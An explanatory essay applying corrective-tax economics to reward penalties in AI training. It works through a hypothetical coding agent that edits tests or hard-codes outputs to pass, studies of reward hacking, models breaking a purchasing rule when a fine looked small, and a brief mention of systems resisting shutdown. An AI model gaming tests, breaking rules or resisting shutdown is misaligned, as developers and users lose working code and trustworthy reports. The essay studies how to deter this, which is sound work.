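# Corrective penalties on AI actions and the distortions they cause elsewhere

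## What a corrective penalty is and how it acts on an AI system

A corrective penalty is a charge on a harmful act, set according to the harm the act does to others. Governments levy such charges on pollution and tobacco. Developers of AI models do something similar in training when they subtract points from a model's score for behavior they want to discourage, such as cheating on a programming test. A firm that faces a tax may drop the taxed activity, but it may also switch to an untaxed activity that does as much damage, or abandon useful work that happens to fall under the tax. A model's behavior can change in the same ways when it is penalized.

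The idea of a corrective penalty goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 described costs that market prices leave out. One of his examples was factory smoke, which harms the neighbors without adding to the owner's expenses. Economists now call such a cost an externality, or external harm, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) defines as an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices do not reflect. A corrective (or "Pigouvian") tax charges the owner for that cost. In the textbook version, the tax rate equals the harm done by one more unit of smoke, and the owner decides how much to cut back.

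In debates about AI, "tax" can also mean a levy on companies. Faivre and Cen discuss charges on the electricity and water that data centers use, and they report that Virginia's legislators approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data center electricity. Such a tax changes a company's costs but may not affect what a model does in any particular run. Another use is the "alignment tax", which markovial, in *Alignment Tax*, defines as the extra developer time, extra computing power or lost performance that comes with making an AI system aligned. A corrective penalty can add to the alignment tax, for example if a penalty on cheating also makes a model worse at honest programming.

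### Training and the penalized reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its policy is the rule that determines those probabilities, and it is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can supply the reward, for example by running tests on code. For tasks that no program can check, such as writing a story, developers often use a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response people would prefer.

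Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, set out the arithmetic of one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each response with the rest of its group:

advantage of a response = its reward − the average reward of the group

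The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. (The original version also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which leaves the signs unchanged.)

The method strengthens whatever scores well, including behavior nobody intended. When OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and used the game's points as the reward, the boat circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Reward hacking is earning reward in a way that does not achieve what the designer wanted. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) retells the boat example and compares a reward function to a contract. People who draft contracts cannot foresee every situation or describe every one they foresee, and some things they can describe would cost too much to verify. Reward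 designers face the same limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard gaps in the reward as routine and largely unavoidable.

A developer who finds such a gap can patch it with a deduction:

penalized reward = R − λ × D

Here R is the task reward, D is the verdict of a detector (a program or second model that checks each attempt for the unwanted act), and λ (lambda) is the weight, the number of points deducted when D is 1. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model with this formula in *HACKTRACE*. Their R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise. Their D is a score between 0 and 1 from a small classifier that reads the model's internal states while it writes code. They tried weights from 0.5 to 10.

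Baldo and colleagues take a reward model's score for a response and subtract half a point for each listed bad habit that a judge model finds in it. Every five training steps, another language model reads a sample of recent responses and may add a habit to the list. Some of these habits are harmful only when repeated across many responses. For example, when Baldo and colleagues trained a counseling model on the reward model alone, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

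In both designs the deduction depends on the detector's verdict, which can be wrong. The AI system can therefore lose points for honest work and keep them after an act the detector was meant to catch.

### A coding agent that can cheat

A hypothetical coding agent writes and runs programs with little supervision. Its developer gives it programming tasks, each with a file of tests, and awards one point when the tests pass. The agent can change any file in its working folder, including the tests. In 30% of runs, it writes code that solves the task. In 50%, it edits the tests so that wrong code passes. In 15%, it hard-codes the expected outputs, so its program recognizes the test inputs and prints the right answers without solving the general problem. In the other 5%, it gives up.

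Suppose that solving the task honestly does no harm, editing the test file does 10 units of harm, hard-coding the program does 20, and giving up does none. Hard-coding might deserve the higher figure because it leaves the test file intact, which gives a reviewer less reason for suspicion. Average harm is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 = 8 units per run. The average reward is 0.95 out of 1, so the agent would look almost perfect to a developer who watched only the score.

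Both kinds of cheating occur in real systems. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, places agents in a folder where they can edit the testing script or hard-code the test cases. How often agents cheat depends heavily on the set-up. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviewed training runs of one of the team's own coding models, after several known loopholes had been closed, and found tampering with tests in 3.69% of runs and overfitting to the visible tests in 30%. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, 82–91% of the model's passing solutions were cheats when there was no penalty, but the prompt told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". When they locked the test file and removed the wording that allowed shortcuts, the rate was about 1%. The invented agent, which cheats in 65 of every 95 passing runs, is therefore more like a model in an experiment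 that invites cheating than a model in ordinary use.

The table shows how training initially pushes each behavior, assuming that a group of attempts contains each behavior in its usual proportion and that the detector flags every harmful test edit and nothing else.

| What the agent does | Share of runs | Harm per run | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage with λ = 0.5 | Advantage with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
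| Solves the task honestly | 30% | 0 | +0.05 | +0.30 | +1.05 |
| Edits the tests | 50% | 10 | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.95 |
| Hard-codes the outputs | 15% | 20 | +0.05 | +0.30 | +1.05 |
| Gives up | 5% | 0 | −0.95 | −0.70 | +0.05 |

Without a penalty, training strengthens both forms of cheating as much as honest work, because all three earn the same point. A half-point deduction makes the advantage of test editing negative and raises the advantages of hard-coding and honest work by the same amount. With a two-point deduction, the many flagged runs bring the group's average below zero, so giving up, which scores zero, becomes better than average. These figures give only the direction of the first update. The agent's final behavior depends on how the shares shift during training and on which behaviors are easy for it to produce.

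### Substitutes, complements and three results

Economists call two goods substitutes when a higher price for one raises demand for the other, as with butter and margarine. Goods are complements when a higher price for one lowers demand for both, as with cars and gasoline. Actions can also be substitutes or complements. For the invented agent, honest work and hard-coding can both substitute for test editing, and a penalty on test editing does not by itself favor honest work over hard-coding.

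At best, the target act, the one the penalty aims at, stops and honest work replaces it. If every run that now edits the tests became an honest solution, average harm would fall from 8 units to 3. If all those runs turned into hard-coding instead, average harm would rise to 13 units, even though the penalty had fully suppressed its target. Economists use the word leakage for harm that moves to acts, places or times that a charge does not cover. Faivre and Cen give the example of a tax on electricity, which may lead AI companies to shift their computing to a place where the tax is lower. Most penalties would produce a mixture of these outcomes. The fraction of deterred acts that reappears as a particular substitute, called the diversion share, determines how far a developer should adjust the charge.

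A penalty can also prevent useful work, a loss known as over-deterrence. This can happen when the penalized action and the useful work are complements, so that discouraging one also discourages the other. An agent that stops touching the test file may also stop writing new tests, which are often worth having. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that 81.5% of the patches that coding agents submit edit a test file. When small bugs were planted in the code to measure the quality of the added tests, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, against 45.6% for the older tests in the same files. If a detector flagged every change to a test file, the penalty would therefore apply to about four patches in five, including many that a reviewer would welcome.

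The agent can also stop editing tests by giving up on the task. If it gave up in every run where it would have edited the tests, average harm would fall to 3 units, the same as if it had solved those tasks, but the developer would get no working code from them. The calculation therefore has to count the value of finished work separately from harm.

### How far the comparison with a tax holds

A tax and a training penalty both make the quantity that steers behavior reflect a harm it had left out, and both leave the act possible. The effect of each depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the penalty. In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the probability and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this account to a pair of models, one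 that answers questions and another that may audit the answers. The paper calls an agent "incentivized" toward a behavior only when the training signal locally raises the probability of that behavior. The model does not have to know about the reward or think about it.

If "incentive" means only this, a training penalty lacks several familiar features of a tax. A tax moves money from a firm to the government. When a developer subtracts points, the model loses no money, nobody receives the points, and the user who received broken code gets no compensation. Faivre and Cen count redistribution and the funding of regulators among the main reasons to tax AI companies. A training penalty can serve neither purpose, because all it can do is correct the model's behavior.

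A penalty in training also usually takes effect later than a pollution tax. A factory owner can read the tax schedule and install a filter before the factory starts running. In training, the model usually has to commit the act, and the detector has to flag it, before the penalty changes any weights. The penalty therefore doesn't directly discourage an act that never comes up in training, and the model may still produce it in use.

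GRPO-style training also works by comparing attempts within a group. If all eight attempts at a task edit the tests, each loses λ points, the average falls by λ, and every advantage stays the same, so the penalty has no effect on that task. This differs from a smoke tax, which gives each factory owner a reason to cut down even if every factory pays equally. A training penalty works only if at least one attempt in the group avoids the flagged act. And because training selects whichever patterns score well, it rewards cheating that escapes the detector as much as it rewards honesty.

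For a developer, the most useful difference is where the motive comes from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that human agents have their own interests, whereas an AI system's designer sets its goal, so in principle the system and the designer should not conflict. They conflict when the stated reward differs from what the designer wanted, since the system may then score well on the reward while doing worse at what the designer wanted. A government that taxes smoke did not create the factory's interest in profit, but the developer of the coding agent did write the rule that awards a point for passing tests. The developer can therefore rewrite that rule, or lock the test file, instead of adding a penalty.

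### Fines and agents that do not value money

Legal scholars have also asked whether fines would change the behavior of AI agents already in use. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts it, because rewards and punishments work on human agents through self-interest, which an AI agent arguably lacks. He adds that a developer who built in self-interest would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that sanctions act through a person's body, assets and feelings, none of which an AI agent has in the usual sense. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects.

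By contrast, *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that a competent agent will respond to liability or the seizure of assets whenever these help or hinder its goals and it learns of them while it works, even if it does not value money for its own sake.

An experiment in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) gives this second view some support, although describing the penalty made some models comply less. Twelve language models each played a company's purchasing assistant, instructed to watch costs, and chose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When told only that the law required certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the models were also told that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini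 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100%. The violation was worth it on cost alone, because the fine only equaled the saving and the company would pay it only if an audit caught the purchase.

A fine stated in words can therefore change what some models do, and a fine that is too small can change it in the wrong direction. But because the fine in the story falls on the company, the result is consistent with a model that takes its employer's costs into account, and gives no evidence that a model responds to a loss of its own.

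A penalty in training does not depend on who is right in this dispute, because the algorithm changes the weights whether or not the model values anything. Kolt also objects that AI agents often do harm because they lack competence, whereas incentives address a lack of motivation, and this objection does apply to training. If the coding agent edits the tests on tasks that it cannot solve, a deduction does not teach it the missing skill, and at first those runs can only become another kind of failure. The model that Jiang and colleagues trained evidently had unused ability, because under strong penalties the share of attempts that were honest and also passed a hidden set of tests rose from 3–6% to 16–17%.

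## Setting the penalty equal to the harm

Pigou's rule sets the penalty equal to the harm from one more act. The legal economist Louis Kaplow describes this rule as the first-best prescription, meaning the right one when nothing else in the economy is distorted.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, use a simple model that leads to the rule. Suppose an act does harm h, and each person who considers it would gain some benefit b, which differs from person to person. If everyone who commits the act pays a penalty t, people commit it only when b is at least t. A small increase in the penalty then stops the people whose benefit was only just worth paying for. Each of them gives up a benefit of about t, and others escape harm of h:

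net gain from deterring one more act = h − t

The gain is positive while the penalty is below the harm and negative once the penalty exceeds it, so the best penalty is t = h. Kaplow and Shavell also include the cost of catching offenders, which makes the best expected penalty somewhat lower than the harm.

The invented coding agent does 10 units of harm when it edits the tests and 20 when it hard-codes the outputs. Suppose cheating sometimes has a real benefit, such as getting an urgent release out on time, and the agent's reward includes this benefit in the same units as the harm. With a penalty of 6 on test editing, the agent would make an edit with a benefit of 8, for a net loss of 2. With a penalty of 15, it would pass up an edit with a benefit of 12, forgoing a net gain of 2. Only a penalty of 10, equal to the harm, avoids both mistakes.

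The same reasoning applies when the agent chooses between the two acts. Suppose editing the tests would bring a benefit of 12 and hard-coding a benefit of 19. Without penalties, the agent hard-codes, for a net loss of 1. With penalties of 10 and 20, editing is worth 2 to the agent and hard-coding −1, so it edits the tests, which is also the better choice for everyone else. Because each penalty equals the harm of its act, the agent ranks the options as the developer would, and the developer does not need to know how readily the agent switches between them.

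Most cheating has no such benefit, since a point for passing a rigged test is worth nothing to the user. Kaplow and Shavell note that if an act's harm exceeds every possible benefit, ideally nobody would commit it, and any penalty above the largest benefit is enough to deter it. The coding agent gains one point by cheating, so deducting either 2 or 10 points makes cheating score worse than giving up. The exact size of the penalty therefore has less effect on whether the agent cheats than on how it cheats.

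### When a penalty affects only its target

Governments tax many things at once, mostly to raise money, and this complicates Pigou's rule. To reduce pollution from driving, a government could tax fuel, but it could also make train tickets cheaper or parking more expensive. In 1975 the economist Agnar Sandmo worked out how a government should set all its taxes on goods when one of them pollutes. He found that the harm appears only in the formula for the tax on the polluting good. That tax combines a part for the harm with a part for revenue, which depends on how strongly demand reacts to the price. Economists call this result additivity.

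Sandmo's result originally rested on restrictive assumptions. Shinotsuka and Sumino (2005), in *A note on optimal taxation in the presence of externalities*, obtain additivity without two that later work usually adopted, "separable externalities" and "independent demands". Roughly, these mean that pollution does not change which goods people prefer, and that the price of one good does not change demand for another. A different paper with almost the same title, *A Note on Optimal Taxation in the Presence of Externalities*, goes further and shows that if the government can tax the harm directly, the best tax is the Pigouvian tax plus whatever tax would be best without the harm, regardless of which other taxes are available.

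The result can fail when the government has too few taxes. Tenhunen gives a case in which people differ in two ways and the taxes on goods have to redistribute income as well as correct the harm. Economists also disagree about how revenue should affect the tax. Jacobs and de Mooij (2015) describe work that divides the harm by the cost to the economy of raising one more unit of tax revenue. That cost is usually above one, so the corrective tax is lower than the harm. A training penalty raises no revenue, so this reason for a lower charge does not apply to it.

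The advice to put the whole correction on the harmful act is the part of additivity that carries over. A coding agent's reward may also include deductions for slow programs or long answers. If a detector can identify harmful test edits, the developer can penalize those and leave the other deductions unchanged, without adding a bonus for honest work or a penalty for opening the test folder.

A penalty equal to the harm deters only the targeted act if four conditions hold. The detector has to measure the harmful act rather than, say, every change to a test file. Each substitute for the act needs a penalty equal to its own harm, or the agent may switch to one whose penalty is smaller than its harm. The developer must know how often the detector catches the act, since a deduction of 10 that applies half the time is an expected penalty of only 5. Finally, the penalty has to change the agent's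 behavior, which in training means that the agent must sometimes produce a better alternative for the algorithm to strengthen.

Even when the better alternative does appear, a penalty equal to the harm may be too weak. Many training methods include a KL penalty, a charge on how far the model's probabilities move from those of the model it started as. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, show how this charge preserves old habits. Under it, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

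its original probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The slanted answer is worth 1 to the user and the neutral one 2. If the developer uses those true values as rewards, with β = 1, the neutral answer rises only to 23%. If the developer exaggerates, with rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69%, and the user's average value goes up from 1.23 to 1.69.

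A developer can't exaggerate without limit, because a very large reward pulls the model far from its starting point and may cause reward hacking or incoherent text. Wang and colleagues therefore derive the best reward that stays between zero and a fixed maximum. It gives the maximum to every response whose true value is above a threshold and zero to those below it. Each prompt has its own threshold, which equals the average true value of the model's responses to that prompt after training on this reward.

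### Marginal deterrence

Pigou's rule penalizes worse acts more, but a developer who wants to eliminate cheating might prefer to give every form of it the largest possible deduction. Becker's account of crime offers some support for this. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters about as much as a guaranteed $100 fine, and it requires fewer police. This suggests that a developer could save effort by using the maximum penalty for everything and checking rarely.

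Stigler (1974, first published 1970) objects in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that people also choose how serious an offense to commit. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, "he had just as well take $5,000". Such a penalty lacks what Stigler calls marginal deterrence, the extra deterrence that comes from punishing more serious offenses more heavily.

The training method from the running example produces this effect. Suppose the agent attempts a difficult task eight times, editing the tests in four attempts and hard-coding the outputs in the other four. With a penalty of 10 for test editing and 20 for hard-coding, the attempts score −9 and −19, and the average is −14. Test editing therefore has an advantage of +5 and hard-coding has one of −5, so training shifts the agent toward the less harmful act. If both carry a penalty of 20, all eight attempts score −19 and every advantage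 is zero, so training no longer favors the less harmful act.

When some attempts are honest, either schedule discourages cheating. With penalties of 10 and 20 and the original mixture of runs, the advantages are +8.05 for honest work, +7.05 for giving up, −1.95 for editing the tests and −11.95 for hard-coding. The gap between the two penalties matters most on tasks where the agent will cheat anyway.

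The all-or-nothing reward that Wang and colleagues derive leads to a similar result, though it seems to conflict with this. Both kinds of cheating fall below the threshold and earn nothing on a task that the model often solves honestly. If the model produces only the two kinds of cheating on a task, the average value must lie between them, so editing the tests earns the maximum and hard-coding earns nothing.

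How steeply penalties should rise with harm depends on how the authority finds offenses. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) study an authority that monitors all levels of an activity at the same rate but can punish each level differently. They find that the expected penalty for minor acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. For serious acts, the expected penalty can rise faster or more slowly than the harm, depending on the relative costs of monitoring and punishment.

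*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) concludes that when people choose among several harmful acts, sanctions may need to rise more with harm than if each person considered only one act, because the steeper scale steers the undeterred toward lesser offenses. This assumes that every act is equally likely to be caught. If the authority can search for each offense separately, the best sanctions are equal, and the authority can instead vary how hard it looks for each offense. A developer with one general detector is in the first situation, while a developer with a separate detector for each kind of cheating is closer to the second.

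California's 1994 "three strikes" law was a large real-world test of flat penalties. A person convicted of a "triggering" offense, a category that ranged from burglary to murder, faced a doubled sentence for the next felony. The sentence for a third strike was 25 years to life or three times the normal term, whichever was longer, and violence did not increase it.

Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order. Under California's three-strikes law, someone who had committed a theft and then a burglary faced a second strike for the next felony, because only the burglary activated the law. Someone who had committed the burglary first faced a third strike, because the later theft also counted. Before 1994 both would have faced similar sentences, so Iyengar could attribute a change in the gap between them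 to the law. The data covered people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999.

The law reduced offending. The chance of committing another crime within two years fell by 9 percentage points (18%) for people facing a second strike and 14 points (28%) for people facing a third. But among people facing a third strike who still committed another crime, the chance that it was violent rose by 9 or 10 points. Robbery and rape made up more of their offenses, and burglary and theft less. Murder did not increase, which fits the theory, since premeditated murder could still bring the death penalty and so still carried an extra deterrent. Some offenders also left the state, and the share of reoffenders who committed their new crime outside California rose by 6 points for those facing a second strike and 8.5 points for those facing a third.

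Iyengar estimated that the drop in offending prevented 148,000 nonviolent and 74,000 violent crimes a year, but that the shift toward more severe crimes added 21,000 violent ones and migration moved about 50,000 crimes to other states. By these estimates, the law reduced violent crime in California overall, but the flat penalty offset part of the reduction.

The shift could also have happened without anyone switching to violent crime. If the law mainly deterred nonviolent offenders, violent crimes would make up a larger share of the crimes that remained. Iyengar accepts that this is hard to rule out, and attributes about three-quarters of the decline in crime to nonviolent offenders. As evidence of switching, Iyengar points out that more of the rapes and assaults after 1994 came with burglary or theft charges, which could mean that some burglars had become more willing to use force. People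 with no strikes also became less likely to commit the offenses that would activate the law. The evidence that crime fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that individual offenders moved to worse crimes.

### Prices and limits

A penalty puts a price on an act and lets the offender decide how often to commit it, while a limit caps how often the act may happen. The two are equivalent when the regulator knows exactly what it costs to prevent each act. In a 1974 article, "Prices vs. Quantities", the economist Martin Weitzman asked which works better when the regulator must choose before knowing that cost.

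If the penalty is fixed, offenders cut back more when prevention turns out to be cheap and less when it turns out to be expensive. With a limit, the number of acts stays the same and the cost varies. For straight-line cost and harm curves, Weitzman's comparison comes down to this formula:

advantage of a price over a limit = σ² × (k − m) / (2k²)

The variance σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost of prevention. The slope k is how fast the cost of preventing one more act rises as the regulator prevents more of them, and m is how fast the harm of one more act rises as acts become more common. A price is better than a limit when k is larger than m, and worse when k is smaller. For example, with σ² = 4 and k = 2, the price is better by 1 unit if every act does the same harm (m = 0), but the limit is better by 2 units if m = 6.

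In the running example, each test edit does 10 units of harm, no matter how many there are, so a penalty of 10 per edit is right whether cheating is easy or difficult to prevent. Suppose instead that reviewers can find and repair 20 bad edits a week, and any beyond that reach customers and do far more damage. A limit close to 20 is then safer than a penalty that might allow 40.

Constrained reinforcement learning combines the two approaches. The developer chooses a ceiling on how often the model may break a rule, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that keeps the model under it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, apply the idea to reward hacking. They compare a model's responses before and after training to work out what the training rewarded, and split that reward into a part that reflects quality and a part that reflects hacking. One of their four repair methods maximizes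 the quality part while keeping the average hacking part under a ceiling, typically 10–20% of its original level. After each round, the method updates the penalty weight λ, which mathematicians call a multiplier:

new λ = λ + α × (average hacking − ceiling), or zero if that is negative

The number α sets how fast λ adjusts. λ rises when hacking exceeds the ceiling and falls when hacking is below it. Beigi and colleagues compare this process to a thermostat. They report that their repair methods reduced hacking while keeping the model's other capabilities within 3% of the original.

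Suppose the coding agent's developer caps test edits at 5% of runs and chooses α = 10. λ starts at 0 and the agent edits the tests in 50% of runs, so λ rises by 10 × 0.45, to 4.5. If the edit rate then falls to 20%, λ rises to 6.0. If the rate next falls to 3%, λ drops to 5.8, and the updates continue until λ and the edit rate settle.

The final multiplier λ is the number of points the agent loses for each edit the detector flags. The developer can check whether the ceiling was sensible by comparing λ with the harm one test edit does, which is 10 units here. If λ settles at 6, preventing one more edit would lower reward by only about 6 points, so the ceiling is too loose. If λ settles at 30, the developer is giving up 30 points of reward to avoid 10 units of harm, and the ceiling is too strict.

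A ceiling of this kind limits an average, so the model can still break the rule in individual runs. It can also exceed the ceiling until λ has risen far enough. This may be tolerable for test edits, because somebody can restore the file. It is much less acceptable for an agent that could delete a company's only copy of its records or publish its passwords.

Irreversible harm favors a firm limit for two reasons. One is that the initial act may do most of the damage, which in Weitzman's terms means that harm rises very steeply. The other is that a developer can raise a penalty that proves too low, but nobody can undo the act that revealed the mistake. Setting the ceiling to zero does not solve the problem, because the rate of violations can never be below zero, so λ could only rise, and only after another violation. It is better to remove the agent's ability to cause the harm, for example by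 denying it permission to delete records, although this would occasionally block a useful deletion.

### Taxes that a planner learns

When several agents learn at once, the harm each one causes may depend on what the others do, and nobody may know the right penalties in advance. *LOPT* (Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax; Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) trains a central "tax planner" to find them. It defines an external harm as an effect on other agents that an agent's own reward leaves out. If every agent is acting in the best way for the group and one switches to a different action while the rest do not change, the harm is the resulting drop in total reward. The ideal tax on that action equals this drop.

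Calculating it directly would require knowing the best joint behavior, so the planner learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the whole environment and every agent's action. It taxes a percentage of each agent's reward and sets the share of the collected reward that each agent gets back. The planner's reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, and an extra term in its training keeps taxes and payments in balance.

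Hua and colleagues tested the method in two games. In Escape Room, one agent earns 10 points by opening a door, but only if others pull a lever, which loses each of them 1 point. Ordinary learning agents stayed put or waited at the door. With the planner, agents in both the two-player and three-player versions quickly learned to escape in a single step, which gave the best possible total reward. The planner taxed the agent that went through the door and rewarded those that pulled the lever.

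In Cleanup, agents earn points by picking apples, but apples stop growing unless an agent removes waste, which earns nothing. The planner brought pairs of agents close to the highest possible combined score, and in a larger game with five agents it outperformed the three other methods Hua and colleagues ran. In one five-agent game, two agents harvested full time and paid heavy taxes, one cleaned full time and received large payments, and two did both.

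The theory behind these results is narrower than the method's name suggests. According to one of the paper's theorems, a planner that maximizes total reward will arrive at something qualitatively equivalent to the ideal tax, but the theorem leaves out how other agents influence one another. Harm is also easy to measure in the games, because all of it consists of points that another agent failed to earn. A user who receives broken code from a coding agent has no score, so a planner that maximized the agents' total reward would not account for the damage.

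### When a fine becomes a price

Every argument so far relies on a penalty making an act less attractive. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a well-known field study, found the opposite. The study followed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay when they came late. After four weeks, six centers chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The other four centers never had one.

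| Average late pickups per center per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini explain this by what parents inferred from the fine. The contract gave a closing time but specified no penalty for missing it, so a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. The announcement of the fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and the earlier fear did not return when the fine was removed.

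The fine was also low. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and a parking ticket 75. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that all fines backfire, and they expect that a very large one would have stopped the lateness. Under Pigou's rule, a fine smaller than the harm would also allow too many late pickups, but the rule alone doesn't explain why there were more than with no fine. To cause that increase, the fine must have replaced another deterrent, such as guilt or fear of an unstated punishment.

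Attempts to repeat the finding have given mixed results. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports a similar experiment in ten other centers, with each family recorded separately. Lateness rose again under the fine, mostly among families that had often been late before, and rose further when the fine ended. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) reports an online survey that described the day-care situation and asked people how they would behave. Respondents expected to be late less under the fine, but the effect disappeared once the fine was removed. The survey also found no sign that the fine changed how they judged lateness morally. The researchers caution that a survey is not a field experiment, and people may not behave as they predict.

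Raising an existing fine seems to reduce the offense, as one would expect. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights after the fine went up. These drivers already knew that the offense carried a fine, so the increase did not suggest that running a red light had become a service they could buy.

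An AI agent is most likely to treat a penalty as permission for an act when somebody describes the penalty to it in words. When told the fine and the low chance of an audit, some models in Okamoto, Erol and Erol's purchasing experiment reacted much as the parents did. A deduction during training isn't described to the agent, but it can still be too small to discourage the act. If the coding agent cannot solve a task and the deduction is half a point, a rigged pass still earns 0.5 and giving up earns 0, so training continues to favor the rigged pass.

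## Choosing whether to penalize the act or a stand-in for it

Pigou's rule requires a penalty on the harm itself, which a developer can rarely impose. The harm a coding agent does may appear weeks later in a customer's software, while the detector can only check what the agent did during training. The developer therefore has to penalize a stand-in, something measurable that tends to accompany the harm, such as a change to the test file. This helps only if an agent that avoids the stand-in usually does less harm too.

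### Correcting a problem at its source

Economists' principle of targeting is to correct a distortion as close to its source as possible. Carbon dioxide from cars is easy to target because it depends on how much fuel they burn. Ito and Sallee (2014) point out in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* that a direct tax on gasoline would be efficient. It gives drivers a reason to buy a more efficient car and to drive less. A fuel-economy rule for new cars encourages only the first, and it can even increase driving because each mile in an efficient car costs less.

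Targeting a harm also means not penalizing features that are merely related to it, as Sandmo's additivity result implies. Heavy cars burn more fuel, but Ito and Sallee show that a regulator who can charge for fuel use directly should not add a charge on weight. Charges on related features can be useful when the regulator cannot charge for the harm directly.

For the hypothetical coding agent, the harm comes from wrong code that passes as correct. The developer could penalize something close to that harm by writing a second set of tests that the agent never sees, and deducting points when a program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. This would penalize both test editing and hard-coding, while leaving the agent free to improve the test file. But good hidden tests take a lot of work to write, and a wrong program can pass them too, so the developer may settle for a signal that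 is easier to obtain.

Governments often tax or regulate something easier to measure than the harm itself. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) lists several examples. The damage from a ton of sulfur dioxide depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby, but US rules are based only on the number of tons emitted. Most road tolls vary little with traffic, and a cigarette tax is the same whether the smoker is alone or in a crowded room.

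### One penalty for acts that do different harm

A stand-in usually lumps together acts that do different amounts of harm. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out the best single charge in this situation, with congested facilities such as roads in mind. If each person's use depends only on the price, the best charge is a weighted average of the harms:

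best uniform penalty = (h₁ × r₁ + h₂ × r₂ + …) / (r₁ + r₂ + …)

Here h is the harm from one more act of a given kind, and r is the number of acts of that kind that stop when the penalty rises by one unit. Acts that the penalty does not change get no weight, however common or harmful they are.

Suppose the coding agent's detector can tell that the test file has changed but not why. Each week the agent makes 50 edits that rig the tests, which do 10 units of harm each, and 50 that add useful tests and do none. Every edit also has some benefit, as in the earlier example of an urgent release, and the benefit varies from edit to edit. If each extra point of penalty stops three rigging edits and one useful one, raising the penalty a little above t has this effect:

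net gain per extra point = 3 × (10 − t) + 1 × (0 − t) = 30 − 4t

The gain reaches zero at t = 7.5, the value Diamond's formula also gives. If useful edits are the more responsive kind, the best penalty is only 2.5.

| | Rigging edits respond more | Useful edits respond more |
|---|---|---|
| Rigging edits stopped per point | 3 | 1 |
| Useful edits stopped per point | 1 | 3 |
| Best penalty on every edit | 7.5 | 2.5 |
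| Weekly gain from that penalty | 112.5 | 12.5 |
| Weekly gain from a penalty of 10 on every edit | 100 | −100 |
| Weekly gain from a penalty of 10 on rigging edits only | 150 | 50 |

Penalizing the stand-in achieves three-quarters of the possible gain in one case and one-quarter in the other, although the agent starts with the same mixture of edits in both. If useful edits respond more to the penalty than rigging edits do, penalizing every edit by the full harm of a rigging edit would be worse than having no penalty, and a penalty of 5, the average harm of an edit, would gain nothing. So before setting λ, the developer needs to know which edits the penalty will stop. The developer could estimate this roughly by doing two short training runs with different values of λ and manually checking a sample of edits from each.

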